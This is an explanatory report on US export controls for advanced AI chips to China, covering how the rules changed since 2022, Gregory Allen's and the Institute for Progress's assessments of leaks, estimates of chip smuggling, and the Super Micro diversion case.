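# Are AI chip export controls leaking? The assessments of the Institute for Progress and CSIS

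## What do the controls forbid?

An export control is a rule that requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States has applied such controls to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, decides on licence applications and pursues violators. It has revised the chip controls repeatedly, both tightening and loosening them, and its latest revision took effect on November 19, 2026.

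An AI chip is a processor that performs a huge number of simple arithmetic operations at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developed from the chips that draw images in video games. The US company Nvidia designs the ones that AI developers most want. The processing capacity used to train and run AI models is called compute, and it depends on how many chips a developer has and how good they are. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working as a single machine, and the finished model uses additional compute for every answer it produces.

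The official case for the controls was largely military. Kendler (2022) argued in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, a public briefing on the first rule, that AI running on advanced chips could speed up military planning and logistics, help with signals intelligence and jamming, and support abusive surveillance. The US government had previously been content to stay a certain distance ahead of China in such technologies, but now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

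### The two measures of October 2022

The first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), defines the chips it covers by two numbers and does not depend on any definition of AI. The control applies only to chips that reach the limit on both.

One is processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit is 4,800. Multiplying by length adjusts for the fact that a chip can perform more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. BIS uses the theoretical maximum, which it assumes is the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure.

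The other is interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with chips other than its working memory. The limit is 600 gigabytes a second, counting traffic in both directions. BIS set both limits close to the specifications of Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for AI training at the time. The A100's 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second give it a score of 4,992, and its interconnect runs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

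Gregory Allen, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained the double test within days of the announcement in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. A fast interconnect matters much more when thousands of chips work together in a data centre than in a games console. By restricting only chips with both high processing performance and a fast interconnect, the government could leave the trade in powerful consumer chips alone. The weakness was that a designer could keep the processing performance and slow the interconnect to avoid the rule, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800.

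Exporting a chip above both limits to China requires a licence, and BIS reviews most applications under a presumption of denial. Allen called this "de jure a new license requirement but de facto a ban". The requirement applies to every buyer in China, civilian or military, and Allen traced that breadth to the failure of an earlier control. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. Shell companies, which exist to hide the real buyer, kept obtaining the chips for the centres.

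Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls also cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so a Taiwanese or Korean manufacturer needs a licence too. BIS also restricted the machines and components that China might use to produce its own advanced chips.

### How the rules have changed

- October 2022. BIS released the rule on October 7, and the chip limits took effect on October 21.
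- October 2023. BIS dropped the interconnect test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Any chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and so did chips scoring as little as 1,600 if they had enough performance density, meaning processing performance divided by the chip's area. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, describes the change as an acknowledgement that weaker chips can add up to a great deal of compute. The same revision extended restrictions to 43 more countries. It also tied the licence requirement to a buyer's headquarters as well as its address, as the trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* noted.
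- December 2024. BIS barred sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy, from the HBM2E generation upwards. It also put 140 more companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign firms that exporters may not supply without a licence.
- January 2025. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* dealt with foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs. Foundries must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for instance because the designer is one that BIS has approved. In the same month BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
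- April 2025. The administration blocked exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to fit beneath the 2023 limits. It reversed course in July.
- December 2025. President Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip. BIS turned the decision into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026.
- May 2026. In guidance of May 31, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent needs a licence for controlled chips wherever it takes delivery. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates that requirement to November 2023; some exporters had evidently wondered whether it lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule.
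- November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) brought large-scale renting of chips to Chinese companies under licence. It added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion to other countries, though buyers with US parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. It also narrowed the ways in which a foundry can overcome the January 2025 presumption, and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Unusually, the press release from BIS (2026) credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

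### What China may buy now

Chips below the control limits need no licence, although the 2023 revision requires sellers to notify BIS about some that fall just short. BIS's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), divides chips above the limits into two classes. BIS considers applications case by case for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which include Nvidia's H200 and its rival from AMD, the MI325X. The presumption of denial remains for anything stronger, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300). The H200 belongs to the previous generation, Hopper, along with the H100, H800 and H20.

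The ceiling for case-by-case review is therefore more than four times the performance at which the October 2022 rule began to restrict chips. BIS will now consider licensing an Nvidia chip that it would almost certainly have refused in 2023.

An exporter applying to sell to China must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese recipient must run know-your-customer checks to establish who its customers are and who owns or controls them, and the application must list remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

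The effect of these rules also depends on how strictly officials apply them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

The easing is also limited to direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, the presumption of denial still applies. The November rule does not seem to have changed any of this, since a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), does not list the H200 policy among the changes.

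### Four routes to compute

The simplest way for China to obtain compute is to buy it legally. Chinese firms have bought chips that Nvidia designed to fall just below the limit in force at the time, and they can now buy more powerful ones under licence.

Smuggling means moving controlled chips into China in breach of US export law, usually through a third country. Officials often call it diversion. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) draw on press interviews in which Chinese sellers described working through several distributors and overseas shell companies. An exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules wilfully, so a manufacturer whose chips end up in China through a dishonest customer may have done nothing criminal.

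With remote access, a Chinese company uses chips in a data centre in another country over a network, usually by renting them from a cloud provider. Until November 2026 the controls did not plainly forbid a company with no Chinese parent from buying chips for a data centre in Malaysia, say, and renting them to a Chinese developer. BIS now takes a harder view of some of those past arrangements, in assertions that Morrison Foerster calls significant but contestable. The new rule requires a licence once a data centre, or a linked group of them, gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is roughly 760 H100-equivalents, a measure of processing power relative to one Nvidia H100. The requirement does not cover smaller rentals or the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Data centres already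 above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Finally, China can use chips of its own design, and whether this is legal depends on who makes them. If a foreign foundry makes them without a licence, the transaction breaks US law, so a Chinese designer has reason to order through a shell company. Huawei obtained chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC by this kind of route. If a Chinese foundry such as SMIC makes them, no finished chip crosses a border, so US controls can restrict only the inputs, chiefly manufacturing equipment, design software and memory. Any illegality then lies mostly in how the foundry obtained those inputs.

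### What counts as a leak

Broadly defined, a leak is any route, legal or illegal, by which China gains compute that the controls aimed to deny it, but that aim has changed. Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model on a thousand H200s. It gets much the same compute however it gains access to the chips, but the legality differs. The chips could be in Shenzhen legally, under a BIS licence, or illegally, after being routed through a shell company. If they are in Malaysia and belong to a local cloud company, the arrangement was arguably lawful in October 2026 but needs a licence in December.

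If the question is whether the law is working, smuggling and foundry orders placed through shell companies count as leaks, and the rest can be treated as policy. If the concern is hardware in China's possession, which no foreign government can later switch off, licensed sales and chips made in China also count, but rentals do not. If the aim is the largest possible lead, as Kendler stated in 2022, every route counts, and BIS's own decision to license the H200 may be among the largest leaks. A defender of that decision would answer that sales a government chooses to allow are not leaks, and BIS did present the change as a way to secure American leadership in AI.

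When Grunewald and Fist estimated what share of China's newly acquired compute was smuggled, they compared smuggled compute with legally exported H20s and Huawei chips made by SMIC and TSMC, but left out rented compute. Including it would lower smuggling's share and raise the total compute that reaches Chinese developers.

### Who has assessed the controls

Two groups of researchers have examined these routes in unusual detail. Allen wrote about the controls at CSIS from 2022 to 2025, as founding director of its Wadhwani AI Center. CSIS takes no institutional positions, so the judgements are his own. He has since founded Decision Tree Research, an independent firm that studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies, and SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen* lists him as the firm's chief executive. In March 2026 an episode listing on Play Podcasts still described him as a senior adviser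 to the CSIS centre.

The other group works at the Institute for Progress (IFP), also a think tank in Washington. Tim Fist is its director of emerging technology policy, and Saif Khan, Tao Burga and Georgia Adamson have written there on chip exports and enforcement. The group's best-known smuggling estimate comes from a June 2025 paper that Fist wrote with Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), published it rather than IFP, and Fist held an adjunct post there at the time.

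Adamson did research for Allen's 2025 paper on the controls before co-writing IFP's analysis. Allen also interviewed Khan and Adamson about their work in November 2025, so the two groups should not be read as opposing camps.

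## How did Gregory Allen judge the controls?

Allen supported the October 2022 rule but doubted from the first week that BIS could enforce it. By March 2025 he was much more critical of how two administrations had designed and enforced the controls, though he still wanted the United States to keep them.

### The first warnings

In his October 2022 paper for CSIS, Allen wrote that the rule aimed to deny China four things: advanced AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them and the components for building those machines. Blocking chip sales alone would have left the Chinese market to Chinese designers, so the government also tried to stop them from producing a substitute. Allen called this "strangling with an intent to kill". He expected the effect to grow because officials planned to keep the performance limits fixed while chips elsewhere improved.

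He then listed several problems. Chinese organisations could change shell companies in "a matter of days or weeks", but the Commerce Department had not added even Cambricon, a leading Chinese AI chip designer, to the Entity List in time for the announcement. A related rule change on the same day let BIS block exports to a suspect organisation within 60 days, which was faster than before but still slower than organisations could change shell companies.

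Allen also worried about Chinese-owned data centres outside China, which the rule did not cover. A few large cloud companies might order 10 percent more chips than they needed abroad and send the surplus to China. BIS addressed part of this problem a year later, when it tied the licence requirement to the location of a buyer's headquarters. But Allen's list did not include the double test of performance and interconnect speed, which was the most important weakness in the first year.

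### The case for more enforcement

In November 2022 Allen and two colleagues, Emily Benson and William Reinsch, examined BIS in CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*. Current and former staff told them that the bureau's analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel, and that the government's trade databases crashed routinely. The three proposed that Congress give BIS an extra $25 million a year for five years to pay for commercial data, a system to link it with government records, specialist analysts and training.

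Such a system would compare records that analysts don't have time to check by hand. If a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe had the same phone number as a firm supplying engines to the Russian military, the software would flag the match and a person would decide whether to investigate. More flags would mean more inspections, so the proposal added $18.4 million a year for 48 enforcement posts and $1.2 million for secure offices, bringing the total to $44.6 million.

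The authors thought the technology could make analysts five to ten times as productive. That figure deserves some caution, because they based their costings partly on conversations with technology providers, and Accrete AI, an AI software company, helped fund the work. The request for staff was simpler to justify, since BIS investigators already had more leads than they could follow.

In *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, his April 2023 testimony to a congressional advisory commission, Allen (2023) repeated the proposal and explained why chips are harder to police than the machines that make them. Chipmaking machines are large and need the supplier's engineers long after the sale, while chips are small and need no such help. Former officials had told Allen's team that a foreign military could set up a shell company in days, while the US government might take years to uncover it, if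 it ever did.

### Huawei's phone

On August 29, 2023, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main chip SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. Smaller nanometre figures label more advanced generations of manufacturing technology. The October 2022 equipment controls had aimed to push Chinese manufacturers back to technology less advanced than 14 nanometres, but Allen concluded in CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* that SMIC had advanced instead.

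Allen blamed much of the failure on the wording of a 2020 policy, in which the first Trump administration told officials to presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. Almost no items meet that test. Industry sources told him that a factory moving from 14 to 7 nanometres sometimes reuses more than 90 percent of its equipment, so SMIC could legally buy most of what it needed. It stockpiled machines before October 2022 and kept buying from Japan and the Netherlands, whose own controls took effect only in July and September 2023.

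Another CSIS paper, *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, took a milder view. It treated the phone as a sign of weaknesses in the controls but argued that they were still limiting production at scale. Raimondo said there was "no evidence" that China could make such chips in volume. Allen's later reporting gives some support to both readings. By early 2025 SMIC was processing about 20,000 silicon wafers a month at 7 nanometres, but only about a fifth of the AI chips on each wafer worked fully.

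In an interview with The Wire China in late 2023, Allen said that either of two opposite policies would make sense. The United States could sell China almost everything and spend the profits on staying ahead, or sell almost nothing to deny China the means to replace American suppliers. Instead, he said, it had ended up with "the worst of all possible worlds" by announcing that it meant to hold China back while continuing to sell it much of the equipment.

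### How the A800 and H800 got through

Allen gave his fullest account in March 2025, in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Two months earlier, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released R1, a model broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model underlying R1, on Nvidia H800s. Allen judged that DeepSeek's success owed a great deal to flaws in the October 2022 rule, which had left the H800 legal to sell to China.

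The rule restricted a chip only if it reached both limits, and Nvidia needed to lower just one number.

| Chip | Processing performance (limit 4,800) | Interconnect in gigabytes a second (limit 600) | Licence needed under October 2022 rule | Licence needed under October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
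| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |

The slower interconnect hampered large training runs less than officials had hoped. In 2023, Allen cited reports that it reduced performance by 10 to 30 percent when training large models, a loss that a subsidised Chinese company could absorb.

Government sources told Allen that officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. The officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip between the two limits, and did not know that it could alter chips it had already made. Large chips often have small manufacturing defects, so Nvidia builds in spare parts and tiny electrical fuses. It can blow a fuse to switch off a faulty part and still sell the chip. According to Allen's industry sources, Nvidia turned A100s into A800s by blowing fuses that slowed the interconnect. The H800 needed minor re-engineering as well.

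Former officials told Allen that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS did not change the rule until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China between October 2022 and October 2023, although that total includes chips that few people used for AI. The change did not affect chips already delivered, and Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said it had enough A800s and H800s for several years.

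Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but industry sources told him that big operations were moving H100s by early 2024. His explanation was that nobody smuggles a chip when a legal one is nearly as good. The timing fits, though a worldwide rush for AI chips in 2023 would also have made smuggling more profitable. His explanation is also slightly at odds with his April 2023 testimony that China was already evading the chip controls flagrantly and too often succeeding. But his evidence then was mostly about American parts in Russian weapons and purchases by the Chinese military, which involve far fewer chips than a large data centre needs.

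DeepSeek's stock of chips shows how legal and illegal supply can mix. Allen found its account of the H800s credible because many of its engineering methods suit chips with a slow interconnect, but he did not think this proved that it had no other chips. SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had 30,000 or more H20s and at least 10,000 each of the A100, the H800 and the H100. High-Flyer reportedly owned more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls existed, and Nvidia could legally sell H800s and H20s to China for a time. On these figures, only the H100s, a sixth of the total, must have reached China illegally.

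### Huawei's dies, memory and machines

The same paper documents three leaks that helped Huawei produce its Ascend AI chips. The largest involved dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies for shell companies acting for Huawei, and that Huawei now had all of them.

Huawei's newer chip, the 910C, contains two of these dies, so 2 million would be enough for 1 million chips. Some fail during packaging, the step that joins the dies to each other and to their memory. Industry sources say about 75 percent survive, which would leave about 750,000 working chips. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60 percent of an H100's performance when running a finished model. By that measure, the dies were equivalent to about 450,000 H100s.

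Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the United States planned to ban its sale to China, and the ban took effect in December. Industry sources told Allen that Huawei had stockpiled at least a year's supply by then, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. Allen compared the government's conduct to debating a surprise attack and then "attacking without the surprise".

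The third leak took place inside China. BIS had restricted some American chipmaking machines only for certain buyers and uses. According to Allen's sources, two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, promised American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nanometres, and denied any link to Huawei. They and a Huawei factory in Dongguan then passed unused machines to SMIC's most advanced plant, in a deal completed in early 2025. SMIC already had plenty of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers, but it was short of American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting material.

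Allen relies on unnamed sources for nearly all of this, including the number of dies, the packaging rate, the memory stockpile, the transfer of machines, the account of the fuses and the claim about December 2022. The TSMC story has some outside support, since a Taiwanese official, also unnamed, told the *New York Times* that the chips had ended up with Huawei. Such sources can disagree. Two sources told the *Financial Times* that the share of working AI chips at SMIC had risen to 40 percent, while Allen's sources insisted that it was still 20 percent.

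### Why Allen still defended the controls

Allen described many leaks but did not give up on the policy. One reason was that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek also suffered outages and stopped accepting new users after R1 made it famous. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought it had run short of compute.

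Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much compute as their foreign rivals to get the same results. Allen attributed this to using the H800 instead of the H100. That is hard to reconcile with the 10 to 30 percent penalty he had cited in 2023, and Liang was probably counting other handicaps too.

Allen then said he thought it "entirely possible" that China would have moved ahead without the controls. Before they took effect, leading Chinese firms were producing more AI patents than American firms and spending nearly as much on data centres. Nobody can test his claim, and patents are a weak guide to who will train the best model. But the limits on compute may still have made a difference, even though DeepSeek succeeded under them.

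His remaining argument was that the A800s and H800s sold to China left fewer chips for American buyers. Nvidia could sell every chip TSMC could make for it, so a chip that did not go to China went to another customer, usually an American one. This argument holds only while chips are scarce. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) returned to the question after the government allowed H200 sales to China, which IFP thought could reach one million chips.

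### Did the controls spur China on?

Angela Zhang, a law professor in the United States, drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. She argued that US limits on China's access to chips had "inadvertently spurred its innovation". Allen accepted a narrow version of this argument, because DeepSeek had developed methods suited to the H800 when that was the chip it could get. But he pointed out that DeepSeek's gains were in line with an existing trend, that American laboratories were pursuing efficiency just as hard, and that High-Flyer had been preoccupied with efficiency before the controls began.

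The case is stronger for chipmaking than for AI models, and Allen had argued much of it himself. He wrote in 2023 that American policy since 2018 had frightened Chinese companies into replacing their American suppliers without preventing them from doing so. In 2019, the memory manufacturer YMTC had put 800 employees to work full time on replacing its American suppliers.

Some of his CSIS colleagues were more critical. In *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell called the controls "at best a short-term palliative". They argued that China had redoubled its efforts, while American companies had lost revenue that would have paid for research. In *From Reaction to Strategy*, Barath Harithas compared the leaky controls to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. The Information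 Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that the controls had made Huawei a stronger competitor and cost American firms $33 billion in sales to the company between 2021 and 2024.

David Feith, a former National Security Council official, answered this line of argument before a Senate committee in June 2026. Feith (2026) observed in *AI and the American Dream* that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without facing comparable American controls, so its drive for self-reliance does not depend on them. That is a good reason to think China would have tried to make its own AI chips anyway, but the controls may still have added urgency, since Huawei turned to SMIC only after losing access to TSMC.

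Allen judged that the worst choice is to "regulate aggressively but with large loopholes and weak enforcement". The drawbacks of a control begin when the government announces it, because Chinese buyers stockpile and American companies start to lose customers, but the benefits depend on keeping the chips out of China. Allen thought that the first Trump administration and much of the Biden administration had chosen this approach. He added that it brings none of the possible strategic benefits, which overstates his case, since he says in the same paper that the controls did much to slow China down.

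### Did Huawei get its millions of chips?

Allen predicted in March 2025 that China would have millions of Ascend chips "within the next year or two". He based this partly on SMIC's plan to process 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres by the end of that year. Each wafer holds about 80 Ascend dies, and about 16 of them would work. At that rate, SMIC would produce 800,000 working dies a month, enough for 400,000 910Cs, or about 300,000 after packaging losses. That would be 3.6 million a year. Allen warned that SMIC was unlikely to give all its capacity to Ascends, and said he did not know how much memory Huawei had.

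Later estimates are far lower. Feith quoted figures from IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which forecast that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, roughly 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million forecast for the United States. A B300 is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so on Allen's 60 percent figure Huawei's output would equal some 260,000 to 670,000 910Cs. Adding the TSMC dies, some of which Huawei may already be using for that output, gives about a million chips or somewhat more. The total reaches two million if each die counts as a chip, as it does in the older 910B.

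Huawei's sales support the same conclusion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, after $7.5 billion in 2025. If Huawei sold two million chips over those two years, their average price would be below $10,000. The sales figures in Allen's paper suggest that Nvidia had earned up to $17,000 for each H20 it sold in China. However, Huawei keeps some chips for its own data centres, so its revenue understates its output.

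One of those data centres is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates from satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the site's cooling equipment that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, on 910B and 910C chips. Allen had thought Huawei and DeepSeek had a "credible path" to a single cluster of a million Ascends, equal to about 600,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger has less than a seventh of that, and Epoch AI projects only 141,000 by early 2028. The estimate gives no sign of a cluster on the scale Allen described, though it covers only one site and doesn't show how many chips Huawei has elsewhere.

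Allen's estimate of the number of chips was therefore roughly right, on a generous count, but his estimate of the compute they would provide was too high. He had noted that Ascends were much worse than Nvidia's chips for training. Some Chinese developers now use domestic chips for training as well. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a report by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

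Memory seems to explain much of the shortfall. Six months after Allen's paper, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) identified it as the bottleneck in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much compute from each gigabyte. Multiplying these gaps puts Huawei's output at about half a percent of Nvidia's. Allen criticised the memory ban for coming as no surprise, but it may have become one of the more effective controls once the stockpile ran down. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow to 11-fold by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte to widen to ninefold. Huawei's output would then still be about 1 percent of Nvidia's.

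## How much smuggling is there, and why is it not stopped?

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so any estimate of the total has to be inferred from known cases. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had entered China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. In October 2023, they had given only a 50% chance that the 2024 figure would exceed 12,500.

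### The evidence for large-scale smuggling

Two of their four arguments give reasons to expect smuggling but do not measure it. The first is that Chinese firms have a long record of moving restricted American technology. Nikkei Asia found that shipments of US chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022, despite sanctions. The second is that Chinese developers had a strong motive. Of 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, and the best banned chip was about seven times as good for training as the best one China could legally import.

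The third argument rests on journalism. Reporters interviewed brokers who sold hundreds or thousands of chips at a time, some of whom relabelled shipments as tea or toys. The Information traced one case in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped the company set up a local shell company with a website and email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre where Nvidia's inspectors could see the chips. The chips went to China some weeks later.

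Finally, the authors searched three Chinese online marketplaces for H100s and H200s and found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Multiplying these averages by the number of each type of listing gives 98,400 chips, which is evidently how the authors got their figure of around 100,000.

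That total is uncertain because only some sellers on one of the three sites, Baidu Tieba, gave any stock figure, and it depends on the assumption that all the other sellers had as much. Some listings were probably fake or for counterfeit goods, and two brokers might advertise the same servers. On the other hand, the largest buyers would negotiate directly rather than use a public marketplace. Grunewald and Fist treated the listings mainly as proof that a market existed.

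### How the estimate works

The estimate of the total extrapolates from scattered cases using a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity and records the spread of results. The simulation covers two routes.

On the first route, many small sellers obtain chips from resellers in other countries through shell companies. The model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a month. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers advertising openly, and the model uses a range of 38 to 150. Monthly sales range from 17 to 1,000 chips per seller.

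A simple illustration, not the authors' own calculation, shows how much the annual total depends on each seller's monthly sales. If 70 sellers each sold 130 chips a month, a mid-range figure, they would sell about 109,000 a year. At 17 a month each, the total would be about 14,000, and at 1,000 it would be 840,000.

Grunewald and Fist write that news reports imply an average of about 200 chips per seller per year, or 17 a month, which their model uses as the bottom of that range. Their reason is that single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips suggest that a few sellers handle far more than the rest. But Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that reporters are also more likely to hear about big orders. An actual average of 200 would mean that the first route carried about a tenth of the headline estimate.

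In the second route, smugglers set up a real cloud company in South or Southeast Asia, buy in bulk from server makers and send part of each purchase to China. The model assumes one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. It assigns a 75 percent chance that only the first route was in major use in 2024, a 20 percent chance that both were, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework is wrong.

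If the result is right, smuggled chips supplied between 1 and 40 percent of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a median estimate of 10 percent. For inference (running finished models), the range is 1 to 30 percent, with a median of 6 percent. The inference share is lower because the H20, which Nvidia could then sell legally, is unusually efficient at inference. This estimate relies on the assumption that the H20 achieves 80 percent of its peak processing speed in inference, compared with 12 percent for an H100.

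### Later estimates

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute. Its figure for 2024 alone is close to the earlier estimate. The median is almost five times as high because it is a running total that includes 2025 and measures processing power instead of the number of chips.

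| Period | Grunewald and Fist, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | no estimate | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 |
| Total to end of 2025 | no estimate | 466,000 | 663,000 |

The ranges in brackets are 90 percent intervals, and the medians do not add up exactly. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are much more powerful, so compute grew faster than the number of chips.

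Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. The first method tracks resale inside China and uses Grunewald and Fist's figures for sellers and sales, so its agreement with their estimate is weak confirmation. The second is more independent because it starts from the exporting side. Epoch AI added up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered that figure to account for false or exaggerated claims and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

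The second adjustment matters most. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of diverted compute is discovered, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody knows whether chip smugglers are as easy to catch as tax evaders. If most large schemes have already been discovered, the true total is near the bottom of the range.

The cases of Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for almost nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Both involve bulk purchases through a company in Southeast Asia, which resembles the route that Grunewald and Fist thought less likely for 2024. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, may not have gone to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none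 did.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, searched official records and found much smaller quantities. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. In trade data, C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the price the universities paid, $13.4 million would buy fewer than 500 chips. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade, and smugglers do try to stay out of such records. Still, its work is much better evidence that the routes exist than it is for any estimate of the total. C4ADS also found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

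National trade figures are harder to interpret. Taiwan exported almost $1.9 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of those computers may have gone on to China, but American companies such as Oracle were also building large data centres in Malaysia.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. The alleged scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). BIS placed export controls on the H800 that month, so the timing fits Allen's view that smuggling grew once the legal alternative disappeared.

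Prosecutors allege that the servers went to a company in Southeast Asia that could not use so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The defendants allegedly used dummy servers to satisfy auditors. Investigators have surveillance footage that reportedly shows one defendant using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers for the dummy servers.

The $2.5 billion is the value of everything sold to the intermediary. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, all from April and May 2025, although prosecutors apparently believe that most of the rest went there too. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion would be about 80,000 chips, more than half of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for all of 2024.

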